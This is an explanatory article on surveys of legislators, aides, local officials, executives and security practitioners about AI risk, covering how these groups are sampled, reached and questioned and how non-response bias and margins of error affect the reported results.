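# Surveys of policymakers, legislative staff, executives and security professionals on AI risk

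## Who is asked, and what the surveys ask about

Elite surveys on AI risk are polls of people who hold power over AI policy or over how large organisations use AI. Respondents include legislators, their aides, local politicians, civil servants, chief executives, military officers and national-security officials. Pollsters and academics ask them what harm they expect from AI, which laws they would support, which they think will pass and how much they use AI themselves. Most of these surveys came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and AI became a regular subject of legislation.

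Some survey questions about "AI risk" cover misinformation, surveillance or lost jobs. Others cover catastrophic AI risk (the chance that AI causes harm on a global scale, up to human extinction) or loss of control (AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control). An official may worry a great deal about job losses and hardly at all about extinction, so a figure for "concern about AI" means little unless the reader knows which harms the pollster named.

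### The groups

Survey researchers use "elite" to mean a person whose position gives them unusual influence over public policy or a large organisation, such as a senator's chief of staff. Merit is not a criterion, so a gifted programmer without such a position does not count.

Legislators are a small group, with 535 voting members in the US Congress and 650 in the British House of Commons. Their staff draft bills, brief them and often answer for them. Headlines use "Hill staff" for groups that differ in size and age, depending on the pollster. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) counts 12,000 aides on Capitol Hill, with an average age of 27. The Canvass, a recurring poll by the Washington news outlet Punchbowl News and the firm LSG, targets a smaller and older group. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol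 Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), about half the respondents had worked in Congress for more than ten years. Of all respondents, 37% were chiefs of staff, 23% were communications directors and 11% were legislative directors, so a good part of the sample handles the press rather than the text of bills.

Local officials run counties, cities and townships. Civil servants are not elected; they carry out the law and buy government systems. Some surveys of civil servants cover only those in technical roles. For example, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed federal IT decision-makers and "influencers" who work on AI or cybersecurity. Executives decide how companies build or adopt AI, and pollsters usually ask them about risks and opportunities for their business.

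National-security practitioners are the most loosely defined category. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, sought people with significant experience in fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, military planning and diplomacy for *AI and the Future of National Security*. It accepted current and former officials, as well as academic and technical experts. About 17% of respondents had worked in or for Congress, so the categories overlap.

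AI researchers are not among the groups covered here, although many of them are influential. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier surveys by audience into the general public, AI experts, and elites such as chief executives, academics and policymakers. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) notes that surveys of the expert community are more technical and ask, for instance, when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Researchers can answer that question from their own work with the systems. Legislators' answers are mostly second-hand, and are of interest because legislators may act on them. The Institute for Security and Technology also asked the practitioners it surveyed when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most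 mental work) will arrive. Their answers are evidence of what security officials are preparing for, but deserve less weight as forecasts of the technology.

### Why survey elites at all

Horowitz and Kahn argue that officials' views on AI matter because officials regulate it, decide whether government adopts it, and influence what the public thinks. Most citizens cannot follow every policy question, so they take cues from politicians they regard as relevant, as Americans have done on climate change. The public sometimes influences politicians too, but Horowitz and Kahn judge that politicians influence the public more often.

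Hatz and colleagues argue that, without a comprehensive federal AI law, the states largely shape American AI policy, and that even local officials matter because they help shape state policy. They cite Seattle, whose AI guidelines influenced Washington state law.

Voting records are the usual guide to what politicians think, but there are few on AI. Hatz and colleagues count 191 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2023, of which 14 became law. A bill that never reaches the floor leaves no record of where most members stood, and a survey can fill some of that gap. But survey answers don't commit the respondent to anything. A legislator who tells a pollster in confidence that AI needs regulation has not yet faced a party whip, a lobbyist or the text of a specific bill.

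Because there are so few legislators, a shift of opinion among a few dozen of them can decide a bill, while the same shift among a few dozen voters could not. But the same few people also receive many survey requests. According to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025), LSG surveyed senior Hill staff five times that year.

Academic work on these groups has been slow to appear. Hatz and colleagues found relatively few studies of political elites on AI, and the only earlier study of US policymakers they knew of was Horowitz and Kahn's. Much of the evidence since then has come from commercial and advocacy polls, which are usually published with less detail about their methods than a journal requires.

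### Belief, support, prediction and use

Surveys that appear under the same headline may measure four different things.

Some questions measure beliefs about risk, meaning what respondents expect AI to do. Hatz and colleagues asked local officials to rate on a five-point scale whether, between 2025 and 2050, AI would increase or decrease things such as surveillance, misinformation and the probability of war between great powers. The Institute for Security and Technology asked a more exact question, which was how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, by 2050.

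Support for a policy means what a respondent wants government to do. Hatz and colleagues asked whether government should regulate AI, and then whether particular federal measures would benefit the country. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, congressional aides in the CNCT Capitol Pulse poll chose between federal rules, state rules and a mixture. A respondent can favor regulation in either survey without thinking AI is dangerous, for example because a single federal rulebook would be easier for businesses to follow than fifty state ones.

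Predicting what will pass is a judgement about politics. In November 2025 LSG asked Hill staff how likely Congress was to pass a federal law in the following year that would preempt, or override, state AI rules. LSG's survey for Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), asked about the prospects of a federal AI framework. Reporters can easily misread such predictions as views on the policy. An aide who calls a bill unlikely to pass may strongly support it but think it lacks the votes.

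Some surveys ask about the use of AI at work. The consultancy Penta Group asked federal policymakers and senior staff how often they use AI and for which tasks, as reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Researchers at the University of Maryland asked people in local government about barriers to adopting AI, including a lack of trained staff and worries about legal compliance. These barriers are obstacles within the office, so a list of them is not a ranking of dangers to society.

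A hypothetical state senator thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe in her children's lifetime. She opposes a bill before her committee that would license large AI developers, because she expects the biggest companies to capture the licensing agency. She also expects the bill to pass, since the governor wants it. She drafts her speeches with a chatbot every morning. None of this is contradictory, but different pollsters could truthfully count her as alarmed about AI, opposed to regulation, expecting regulation, or enthusiastic about AI.

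Surveys can ask the same respondents different kinds of questions. Horowitz and Kahn asked local officials whether they supported policies favorable to self-driving cars and, separately, whether they would use one themselves, and the two answers differed. In an undated edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, LSG asked aides whether AI regulation would pass that year and how important legislation on AI risk was to the member of Congress they worked for. The second question calls for a proxy answer, given on behalf of someone else, which introduces a further source of error because the aide may misjudge the member's view.

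### How a sample stands for a group

Surveys reach only some members of a group, so the value of their results depends on how respondents were selected. Pollsters select people from a list called the sampling frame. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys American local and state officials, keeps a list of officials whose contact details are public and updates it every year. For the survey by Hatz and colleagues, it drew on elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. This excluded officials of smaller places and anyone whose contact details CivicPulse could not find.

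A pollster may take a random sample from the frame, in which invitations are decided by chance and every name has a known probability of selection. This makes it possible to generalise from a few hundred officials to many thousands. A convenience sample is made up of people who were easy to reach, such as the guests at an event or the subscribers to a newsletter. They may be well informed, but there is no basis for assuming that their average opinion matches that of the whole group.

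Unrepresentative samples are still useful if researchers are candid about their limits. Tech Policy Press' *AI reached local governments before policy did* states plainly that its survey of local-government workers is not nationally representative, and presents the responses as evidence from small governments that few researchers reach. Croce and Siddiki, in *What Municipalities Really Want*, surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, a large share of them from rural towns and villages. Such a survey can reveal a practice or worry that nobody had noticed, but it is a poor basis for estimating what percentage of New York's mayors share it.

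Even when a survey selects officials at random, they choose whether to answer. If those who answer hold different views from those who don't, the results have non-response bias. AI surveys are exposed to this bias because a councillor who finds the subject fascinating or frightening is more likely to open the email. When the pollster YouGov surveyed British MPs for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 108 took part, so the opinions of the other 542 are unknown.

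Pollsters correct part of this bias by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known features of the population. Suppose a legislature is split equally between two parties, and 60 members of party A and 40 of party B answer a poll. If 80% of the A respondents and 40% of the B respondents favour a bill, unweighted support is 64%. Counting each A respondent as 0.83 and each B respondent as 1.25 gives the parties equal weight, and support falls to 60%. But if members who worry about AI were more likely to reply within each party, the weights would not correct for that, because the pollster has no official record of who worries about AI. Ohio State University (2025) warned in a survey of the public that weighting and similar methods "mitigate but do not eliminate" such uncertainty.

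Appraise describes its 108 MPs as representative of the make-up of the House of Commons. Such a claim can be checked for party or region, but not for opinions on AI, which the survey set out to discover.

Whether the published percentages use the weights also matters. CivicPulse calculated weights for Hatz and colleagues from the population of each official's locality, its share of college graduates and the county's vote for Joe Biden in 2020. The researchers used these weights in their statistical models, but the simple percentages in the paper are unweighted. Horowitz and Kahn ran their analysis with and without weights and got substantively the same results. This is reassuring about the features they weighted on, but it doesn't show whether other differences between the sample and the population affected the results.

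The table below lists the main surveys of people in and around government. The counts are not directly comparable. Horowitz and Kahn's 690 includes 135 people who only partly completed the questionnaire, whereas Hatz and colleagues excluded partial responses. Penta's much larger total combines Congress, the administration and the federal agencies, so readers cannot tell from it how many respondents work for Congress. The table omits the CNCT poll because HillFaith gives neither its sample size nor its method. The last column matters because funders usually have a say in which questions are included. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded Horowitz and Kahn, EY sells consulting services to government, and the Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey of security practitioners, campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. These interests don't show that the answers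 are wrong, but they are a reason to read the questionnaire before the press release.

| Survey | Group | Date | Respondents | Recruitment | Who paid for it or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | US local officials | October 2020 | 690 | Through CivicPulse | US Air Force Office of Scientific Research |
| Hatz and colleagues | US local elected officials | April–May 2022; May–June 2023 | 524; 504 | Random samples from CivicPulse's list | Academic team from four institutions |
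| Appraise | UK MPs | May 2023 | 108 | Online, by YouGov | Appraise |
| Punchbowl News | Senior congressional staff | November 2025 | 85 | Online, by LSG, according to job title | Punchbowl News and LSG |
| EY | US federal IT decision-makers and influencers | Report of January 2026 | 200 | Online, with the research firm Market Connections | EY |
| Penta Group, in Axios | US federal policymakers and senior staff | Reported April 2026 | 2,060 | Axios gives no method | Penta Group |
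| Institute for Security and Technology | US national-security practitioners and experts | April–July 2026 | 111 | Targeted by professional experience | Institute for Security and Technology, with support from the Future of Life Institute |

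## Reaching politicians, staff and executives

A label such as "online, by YouGov" in a table of surveys summarizes a long process. The pollster has to define the group, obtain a list of its members, get past the staff who control access to them, persuade them to reply and confirm that the right person answered. People drop out at every step, usually not at random.

### Defining the group and finding its members

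Researchers usually define an elite by the positions people hold. López (2022), in *The effect of sampling mode on response rate and bias*, describes the procedure, which the political scientist Ursula Hoffmann-Lange formalised. The researcher identifies the most influential organisations in a country, then the leadership posts within them, then the people who hold those posts. Their names form the sampling frame. A pollster surveying business leaders could list the chief executives of the 500 companies with the highest revenue. That frame would include the head of a supermarket chain but leave out the founder of an AI company with famous products and low revenue.

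Parliaments publish the names of their members, but other groups are harder to identify. In *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021) describe searching for officials in government agencies and international organisations. Many of these bodies don't list all their staff online, people change jobs often, and a name may be listed without an email address. The researchers worked out missing addresses by combining published names with each organisation's standard email format.

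An election can change who belongs to the target group during a survey. *Surveying individual political elites* (Walgrave and Joly, 2017) describes a 2015 survey of politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Israel voted just before the interviews began, and the team there also interviewed 18 members of parliament who had lost their seats. Walgrave and Joly excluded these 18 from the response rate and the analysis.

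Once pollsters have a list, they can invite everyone on it, draw names at random, or choose people deliberately (purposive sampling). Many specialists prefer purposive sampling because they think too few elites drawn at random would agree to take part. López tested this view on the records of 282 elite samples from 1959 to 2020. The random samples had an average response rate of 80%, compared with 50% for the others. He does not attribute the whole difference to random sampling, because the surveys also differed in other ways, and one Latin American project that samples at random gets unusually high response rates. When he controlled for such factors, the advantage shrank towards zero but never became a disadvantage.

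López also compared the make-up of purposive and random samples, using data on 2,658 members of Latin American party elites. Purposive samples overstated the average age by 2.5 years and random samples by half a year, while the two methods gave similar results for sex and left–right ideology. These findings support random sampling but offer only limited reassurance about purposive sampling, because a researcher who picks people known to care about AI could easily reflect the group's politics accurately while misrepresenting its concerns about the technology.

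### Getting past the gatekeepers

Walgrave and Joly's survey describes in unusual detail how politicians avoid taking part in research. Teams in three countries approached 811 politicians, including party leaders and some ministers, and 395 (48.7%) took part. The participation rate was 65.8% in Belgium, 39.1% in Israel and 27.3% in Canada. All three teams first sent a formal letter, then followed up by phone.

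Access to phone numbers explains some of the difference between countries. More than half of the Belgian politicians had a personal mobile number in a public online database, and most answered the phone themselves. In Israel and Canada, the researchers nearly always had to go through an office. Politicians seem to find it hard to refuse a researcher directly. Only 19 of the 413 Belgians did so, while their staff gave another 53 refusals. Israeli and Canadian offices rarely refused outright. Assistants would promise to call back and never do so, or repeatedly cancel appointments until the researchers gave up.

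The comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from phone numbers, because Canadian members travel long distances to their constituencies and habits of answering surveys differ between countries. The Canadian figure may also be too high, because the team did not contact federal ministers or try again with federal politicians who had refused in the 2013 round.

Gatekeepers also affect who ends up in the sample. Walgrave and Joly estimate that politicians who hold or have held top posts, such as ministers, party leaders and speakers, had a 24% probability of taking part, compared with 45% for other politicians. Members of large parties and politicians with many personal votes were also less likely to agree, while regional politicians were more likely. An AI poll with the same skew would underrepresent the leaders who decide whether a bill gets a vote. No standard correction exists for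 party effects, because they vary by country. In Belgium, members of governing parties were more willing to take part than opposition members, but in Canada they were less willing.

An endorsement can help researchers gain access to politicians. The Canadian letter mentioned that the chair of the politician's own caucus had approved or supported the study. Some researchers go further and ask a party leader or speaker for permission before they contact anyone else. Vis and Stolwijk (2020), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, warn that researchers can lose the whole party if its leader says no, which happened to them. In a survey on AI regulation, where parties may disagree, losing one party would damage the results more than a low response rate spread evenly across the chamber.

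### Winning a reply

Face-to-face surveys get the highest response rates. Vis and Stolwijk compiled 342 surveys of politicians and candidates in 58 countries between 1987 and 2017, and used a statistical model that allows for differences between countries and between survey projects. Compared with face-to-face surveys, response rates were 14 percentage points lower for surveys sent both on paper and online, 21 points lower for mostly paper surveys, 23 points lower for mostly online ones, and 29 points lower for ten surveys that mixed methods in other ways. Researchers often added phone calls or visits to those ten surveys because response was already poor, so the 29-point gap is weak evidence against using calls.

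In the same model, surveys of local and regional politicians also had response rates 16 points higher than surveys of members of the European Parliament. This is one reason academic work on AI has reached American local officials sooner than members of Congress. Another is that there are more local officials to survey. At a 10% response rate, a directory of 5,000 local officials yields 500 responses, while the 650 members of the House of Commons yield 65.

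Persistence can make up for some of this. The Belgian team made up to seven calls and exchanged up to nine emails with a single politician. It needed 3.0 contacts on average to get a final answer from Dutch-speaking politicians and 4.1 from French-speaking ones. A professor whom some politicians knew by name called the Dutch speakers, and a younger researcher made most of the calls to the French speakers. Walgrave and Joly suspect that seniority helped, though they cannot rule out a cultural difference. Vis and Stolwijk questioned 23 researchers with experience of such studies. Many send two or three reminders, and some continue until they get a definite no.

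One team asked Belgian politicians for about an hour of their time. Lack of time was the reason given in 26 of the 36 cases where a politician or aide explained a refusal. Dietrich and colleagues recommend a questionnaire of five to ten minutes. Another solution is to ask each person only some of the questions. In the survey of local officials by Hatz and colleagues, the main sets of questions on AI's effects and on policy contained 32 items, and each official saw a random 15. This makes the results less precise. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policy proposals, so the result for any one proposal rests on about a third of the 1,028 respondents.

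Officials take a risk when they answer surveys, because a leaked opinion can embarrass them or their employer. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021) reports that elites took part more readily when researchers promised anonymity and could point to approval from an ethics board. Promising anonymity limits what researchers can publish. Swedlund had to assure aid officials that she would not identify their institutions, and her samples from each agency were also too small to compare. An AI poll may likewise omit a breakdown by committee or department, because a table with three people in a cell would identify them.

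Some officials also doubt that the researcher is genuine. Dietrich and colleagues arrived at meetings to find officials holding printouts of their photographs and CVs. People who handle classified material wonder who might monitor an online survey, and some agreed to fill in a questionnaire only if the researcher came in person.

A respected sponsor makes a survey request credible. Dietrich and colleagues cite a survey of US foreign-policy elites by Busby and co-authors, who worked with a network involving the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank. They add that a policy partner will usually have its own ideas about the questions. Sponsorship can also bias surveys on AI, because several of the organisations that commission them are known for a position on regulation. Officials who dislike that position can ignore the request, leaving mainly respondents who are sympathetic to the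 sponsor.

**Incentives.** Paying elites to answer surveys is difficult and may not work. Butler and Pereira (2017), in *Are Donations to Charity an Effective Incentive for Public Officials?*, note that rules sometimes bar public officials from accepting payment. Researchers can instead offer to donate to a charity of the respondent's choice or promise a report of the findings, which officials were eager to have, according to Dietrich and colleagues. Heinzel, Weaver and Briggs (2024), in *Incentivizing Responses in International Organization Elite Surveys*, ran an experiment with World Bank staff in which 8.4% of those offered nothing replied. None of the incentives raised that rate, and a lottery for a gift card lowered it by 2.9 points, or about a third. World Bank staff are well paid, and the gift card may have made the email look like spam, so the result may not apply to town councillors.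 Still, it suggests that pollsters should test an incentive on a few people before offering it to everyone.

The rates below show what researchers have achieved with different groups. They don't show which methods work best, because the groups, periods and amounts of effort differ.

| Group and method | Response rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 randomly chosen members of the US Congress, 1959, interviews | 90% | López |
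| Five Nordic parliaments, mid-1990s | 61% (Finland) to 97% (Sweden) | Walgrave and Joly |
| Members of parliament in 15 countries, mostly European, 2009–2012 | 25% on average; 13% in France, 43% in the Netherlands | Walgrave and Joly |
| Politicians in Belgium, Israel and Canada, 2015, in person | 65.8%; 39.1%; 27.3% | Walgrave and Joly |
| US state legislators, by post and online | About 30%; about 10% | Vis and Stolwijk |
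| US business elites and the super-rich, by post | 16%; 7% | López |
| World Bank staff, no incentive | 8.4% | Heinzel and colleagues |

Walgrave and Joly believe that online questionnaires, which are cheap to send, have flooded politicians with requests and worn out their patience. López finds a clear decline in elite response rates over six decades, but Vis and Stolwijk find no trend between 1987 and 2017 after accounting for country, project, method and type of politician. They also see no general sign that repeating a survey discourages people from responding. The two results are compatible if part of the decline comes from a move towards cheaper methods and groups that are harder to survey. Neither dataset covers the AI polls that followed ChatGPT's release.

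### Confirming who answered

An online form cannot show who filled it in, so a poll of legislators may include unlabelled answers from their aides. To confirm each respondent's identity while keeping the answers private, Walgrave and Joly sent an interviewer with a laptop, who stayed in the room but did not look at the screen. Few commercial pollsters will copy this method, because sessions averaged 45 minutes and the Belgian interviews alone were spread over five months.

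Vis and Stolwijk recommend a much easier check, which is to end the survey by asking whether the respondent is a politician or a member of staff. This relies on honesty, but an aide has little reason to lie if the form treats both answers as acceptable. Vis and Stolwijk also repeat older advice from Groholt and Higley to describe the study in simple, general terms, because a politician who receives a detailed explanation is more likely to hand it to a specialist on the staff. A questionnaire about licensing AI developers is likely to be handed over in this way. The specialist will probably have firmer views than the politician, so the poll may make the legislature look more decided about AI than it is.

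Proxy answers also inflate the response rate. If a pollster invites 500 legislators and gets 100 forms back, the response rate appears to be 20%. But if aides filled in 30 of those forms, only 14% of the legislators answered. Polls that openly survey aides avoid this problem, provided their headlines attribute the results to aides and not to Congress.

### Five recruitment routes

| Route | Cost | Access | Typical bias |
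|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel of legislators | High to build, low for each later poll | Fair for backbenchers, poor for leaders | Members willing to join and to keep answering |
| Random draw from a directory of officials | Moderate; the list needs upkeep and most invitations fail | Good where contact details are public | Officials with an interest in the subject |
| Online panel of senior aides | Low for each poll | Quick, with no need to reach the member | Willing aides, who may not share the member's views |
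| Poll of guests at an event | Very low | Reaches people who ignore surveys | The host's guest list, and who turned up |
| Personal invitation through a think tank's network | Little money, much staff time | Reaches people on no public list | People who share the network's interests |

Polling companies sell samples of ordinary citizens, but Walgrave and Joly point out that researchers have no equivalent supply of willing politicians and must start again with each study. Some of the researchers whom Vis and Stolwijk questioned would like to build a worldwide panel of politicians who would answer a single shared questionnaire once or twice a year. This would cut the number of requests, but some politicians would decline to join, and some members would not answer a given poll. If 40% of legislators join and half of those members answer, the pollster can truthfully report a 50% response rate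 although only 20% of the legislature has replied. A buyer should ask for both figures. The same applies to panels of senior aides, such as those used for one-off or repeated online polls of Hill staff, where the buyer also needs to know how many people in each job title received an invitation.

CivicPulse drew its sample for the local-official survey at random from a directory. A pollster who samples this way knows exactly who received an invitation and can compare them with those who answered.

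Yale gathered its widely reported answers on AI by polling chief executives at a summit. Nearly everyone in the room may answer such a poll, but a high response rate does not make the guests representative of executives who were not invited or who stayed away. Military colleges also give researchers access to people who are hard to reach. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, obtained nearly 100 responses from senior officers at two US war colleges and calls them a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. The services will choose their generals and admirals from this group, and he would have had little hope of reaching them by cold email.

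Recruiting through networks is the natural choice when no list exists, as with the national-security practitioners whom the Institute for Security and Technology sought out for their experience. A pollster who recruits this way should record how many people were invited and who suggested them. If members forward the link to colleagues, the pollster can no longer count the invitations or calculate a meaningful response rate.

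### How non-response distorts the result

The size of the error depends on how many people failed to reply and on how different they are:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

The formula follows because the true mean is the average of respondents and nonrespondents, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose that 10% of the officials invited reply to a survey, and that 70% of those who reply are worried about AI, compared with 40% of those who don't. The true figure is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 40, or 43%. The survey's figure of 70% is therefore 27 points too high, which equals the share who didn't reply (0.9) times the gap between the two groups (30 points).

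Such an error can occur even when most officials, worried or not, ignore the email. In a group where 43% are worried, these numbers arise if about 16% of the worried officials and about 5% of the others reply. If the rates were 11% and 9%, the poll would show 48% worried, an error of five points.

With the same 30-point difference between respondents and non-respondents, doubling the response rate from 10% to 20% reduces the error only from 27 points to 24. At the 48.7% that Walgrave and Joly achieved, the error would still be about 15 points. If the two groups differ by only 5 points, a survey with a 10% response rate is off by 4.5. Vis and Stolwijk describe an experiment by Fisher and Herrick in which US state legislators sent about three times as many replies by post as online, yet both samples were representative of the legislators as a whole. A low response rate therefore doesn't prove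 that a survey is biased, though it is a reason to check.

An invitation that names AI risk is likely to widen the difference, because worried officials have more reason to reply than those who find the subject overblown. Polls of the general public have had a similar problem. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Josh Clinton described research on polls from 2020, in which Democrats agreed to take part more often than Republicans and especially independents. Common corrections failed because the partisans who answered were not typical of their own party. Work by Amnon Cavari and Guy Freedman, discussed in the same interview, found that people who consent to interviews are more educated and more interested in politics than those who refuse. In a poll on AI, interest in the subject could affect who responds, as party did in 2020.

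The bias can also run in the other direction. An invitation about "AI and innovation" may attract enthusiasts, and one that sounds technical may put off anxious officials who feel they know too little. The usual advice on recruitment can make these biases worse. Researchers told Vis and Stolwijk to stress a study's social and political relevance. Doing so probably brings in replies, but mainly from people who already think the topic is important.

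Pollsters can test for this by varying the invitation at random. Half the officials receive an email about a survey on AI risk, and the other half receive one about a survey on public policy that includes questions on technology. Both descriptions are truthful, though an ethics board may want the consent page to mention AI. If the first group is far more worried, the wording of the invitation has influenced who replied. With 50 respondents in each group, the difference would have to be about 20 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

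Late replies can also suggest what nonrespondents think. Officials who answer only after the fifth reminder almost didn't answer, so they may resemble those who never did. If worry about AI falls steadily from the first replies to the last, nonrespondents are probably even less worried. Vis and Stolwijk cite early work by Groholt and Higley in which extra effort to raise the response rate revealed no such difference.

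Politicians also leave a public record that ordinary citizens do not. Walgrave and Joly used official sources to compare participants with everyone they had approached, and so discovered the shortage of leaders. A pollster studying AI could also record whether each legislator has sponsored an AI bill, sat on a technology committee or spoken about AI in debate. If a quarter of the respondents have sponsored such a bill but only a twentieth of the legislature has, the sample plainly overrepresents legislators interested in AI, and weighting by sponsorship would partly correct this.

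The most direct test is to phone a random sample of the people who did not reply and ask them one question from the survey. In the example above, if 40% of them said they were worried, the pollster could combine that with the 70% among the original respondents to get the correct 43%. Some will refuse the call too, so it helps to keep the question short, have a senior person ask it and report how many answered.

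## Writing the questions and working out the error

A congressional aide can answer a question about AI for herself, on behalf of the member she works for, or as an observer of Congress. The November 2025 Canvass from Punchbowl News switches between these roles. LSG asked aides how concerned they were about layoffs at large companies, which calls for a personal view. It also asked for a forecast on the preemption of state AI rules, and a quarter of the aides thought Congress was likely to pass legislation "addressing" the subject in 2026.

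The word "addressing" is vague. It covers both a law that voids every state AI statute and one that only stops states from regulating the largest models. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) advises pollsters to write specific questions that each cover one concept.

### Own view, boss's view and forecast

Pollsters who want both an aide's opinion and the aide's estimate of someone else's should ask for them separately. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) asked 101 senior aides, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors, for their own positions on policies such as gun control and the minimum wage. They also asked what percentage of the member's constituents would agree with each policy. Aides whose opinions differed from their constituents' made worse estimates, which suggests that they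 partly assumed that constituents shared their views.

An aide who answers for her boss may misjudge the boss's views, just as she may misjudge opinion in the district. The error is probably smaller because she knows much more about her boss than about the district, but nobody has measured it for AI. A pollster could check some of the aides' answers against the AI bills that members have sponsored or spoken about.

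Forecasts also reflect the forecaster's hopes. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to predict their member's margin in the 2016 election. None of the 75 who gave a usable answer predicted a defeat, and the average forecast was a 35-point win. Most members of Congress win re-election, so many of these aides were right about the result. Still, when Democratic and Republican aides disagree about whether an AI bill will pass, they may have different information about their leaders' plans or just want different outcomes. Asking each aide whether she supports the bill, as well as whether it will pass, helps distinguish these explanations.

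### "Don't know" and "how likely"

Officials are expected to know about policy, so they may guess rather than admit they don't know. Some will admit it if the question lets them. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that only 23% of MPs in the YouGov survey said they understood the implications of AI. A question such as "Have you had a chance to form a view on licensing AI developers?" makes it easier to admit not knowing.

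LSG offered aides "I don't know" as an answer to some questions but not others. When it asked about limits on semiconductor exports, a technical subject closely tied to AI, 19% chose that answer, 23% thought Congress was likely to pass legislation and 58% thought it was unlikely. If LSG had excluded the "don't knows" from the results, they would have been 28% likely and 72% unlikely. If it had not offered the option at all, some of the undecided aides would have guessed, and readers could not have distinguished their guesses from considered opinions.

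Closed questions like these give pollsters numbers they can compare, but elites often dislike the format because they want to explain their answers. Vis and Stolwijk suggest adding an open question at the end. In an AI poll, an official might use it to explain that she opposes a licensing bill because it is too weak.

Questions about catastrophic risk need more care, since "somewhat likely" can mean 30% to one official and 70% to another. Asking for a percentage removes that ambiguity, provided the pollster defines the harm and gives an end date. The same belief can produce very different percentages for different end dates. For example, an official who believes in 2026 that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and that the risk is the same every year, should put the chance at about 2% by 2031 and 28% by 2100.

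The choice of average also matters. If 90 officials answer 1% and ten answer 80%, the median is 1% and the mean is 8.9%. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean mostly reflects the worried minority. A good report includes the whole distribution. A "don't know" box beside the percentage also helps, because some people write 50% when they have no idea.

### Guarded answers

LSG asked aides which party would get most of the blame for the government shutdown. Among Democratic aides, 90% named the Republicans, compared with 34% of Republican aides. These answers may be sincere, or they may repeat what each office was telling reporters at the time. The same problem will grow in AI polls as party leaders take firmer positions on regulation, because aides can repeat the new party line without changing their minds.

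A list experiment is one way to ask about things respondents may not admit. The researcher gives half the respondents a list of harmless statements, perhaps three, and asks only how many are true of them. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group averages 1.2 and the second 1.6, about 40% of the second group counted the sensitive statement as true, though the researcher cannot tell who did. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used this method to estimate that about 45% of senior aides had changed their opinion of legislation after a group gave money to their member's campaign, which few aides would say if asked directly.

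The method needs large samples, which surveys of elites rarely have. With 50 people in each half and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is nearly 40 percentage points. A pollster with a small sample can instead ask respondents about other people. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also asked aides which arguments other offices used to persuade them, and the answers largely matched what aides said about their own reasons. For AI, a pollster could ask how many colleagues in the same party privately favour stricter rules. Respondents would be partly guessing, but they would not have to reveal their own views.

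Confidentiality makes it safer for respondents to be honest but doesn't guarantee that they will be. In *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians* (Janezic and Gallego, 2020), Spanish mayors flipped a coin to find out whether they would receive a report of the results. No one else could see the coin, but about half the mayors should have won. If 70% had claimed to win, for example, two in five of the losers would have been lying. Janezic and Gallego found that a large share of the mayors did lie, and that members of the two major parties lied more. Lying to get a report is different from hiding an opinion about AI, but the result gives reason to doubt that politicians always answer truthfully when nobody can check.

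### The margin of error

Even with perfect wording and honest answers, a sample differs from the whole group by chance. For a random sample from a small population, the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here p is the share giving a particular answer, n is the number of respondents and N is the size of the population. The factor 1.96 sets the margin so that about 95 of every 100 random samples would give a share within that margin of the true one. The last term, the finite population correction, reduces the margin because the pollster already has the answers of n members and is uncertain only about the rest. OpenStax's *Finite Population Correction Factor* recommends using it when the sample exceeds 5% of the population.

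The 108 MPs in the YouGov survey were 17% of the House of Commons. At p = 50%, where the margin is widest, the uncorrected margin is 9.4 points. Multiplying by the correction, √(542/649) or 0.914, reduces it to 8.6 points. If 325 MPs had answered, the correction would have cut the margin from 5.4 points to 3.8. If all 650 had answered, the margin would have been zero. For a sample of 500 local officials from a population of many thousands, the correction makes almost no difference.

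The margin-of-error formula fails when almost nobody chooses a particular answer. None of the 41 Democratic aides thought preemption "very likely" to pass, so p = 0 and the formula gives a margin of zero. But if 7% of all Democratic aides thought it very likely, a random sample of 41 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

### Comparing the parties

Margins are wider for subgroups, because each has fewer respondents. The full Canvass sample of 85 has a margin of 10.6 points at 50%, ignoring the finite population correction. For the 41 Democrats the margin is 15.3 points, and for the 44 Republicans it is 14.8. When readers compare the two parties, the errors in both results count, and the smallest gap that stands clear of chance is:

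1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With both shares near 50%, this threshold is 21 points. If 58% of Democratic aides and 42% of Republican aides supported an AI bill, the 16-point gap could easily be due to chance in who answered. Correcting for population size would not change that. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues reported 101 replies at a response rate of 9.6%, so they invited about 1,050 senior aides. In a population of that size, the threshold falls only to about 20 points.

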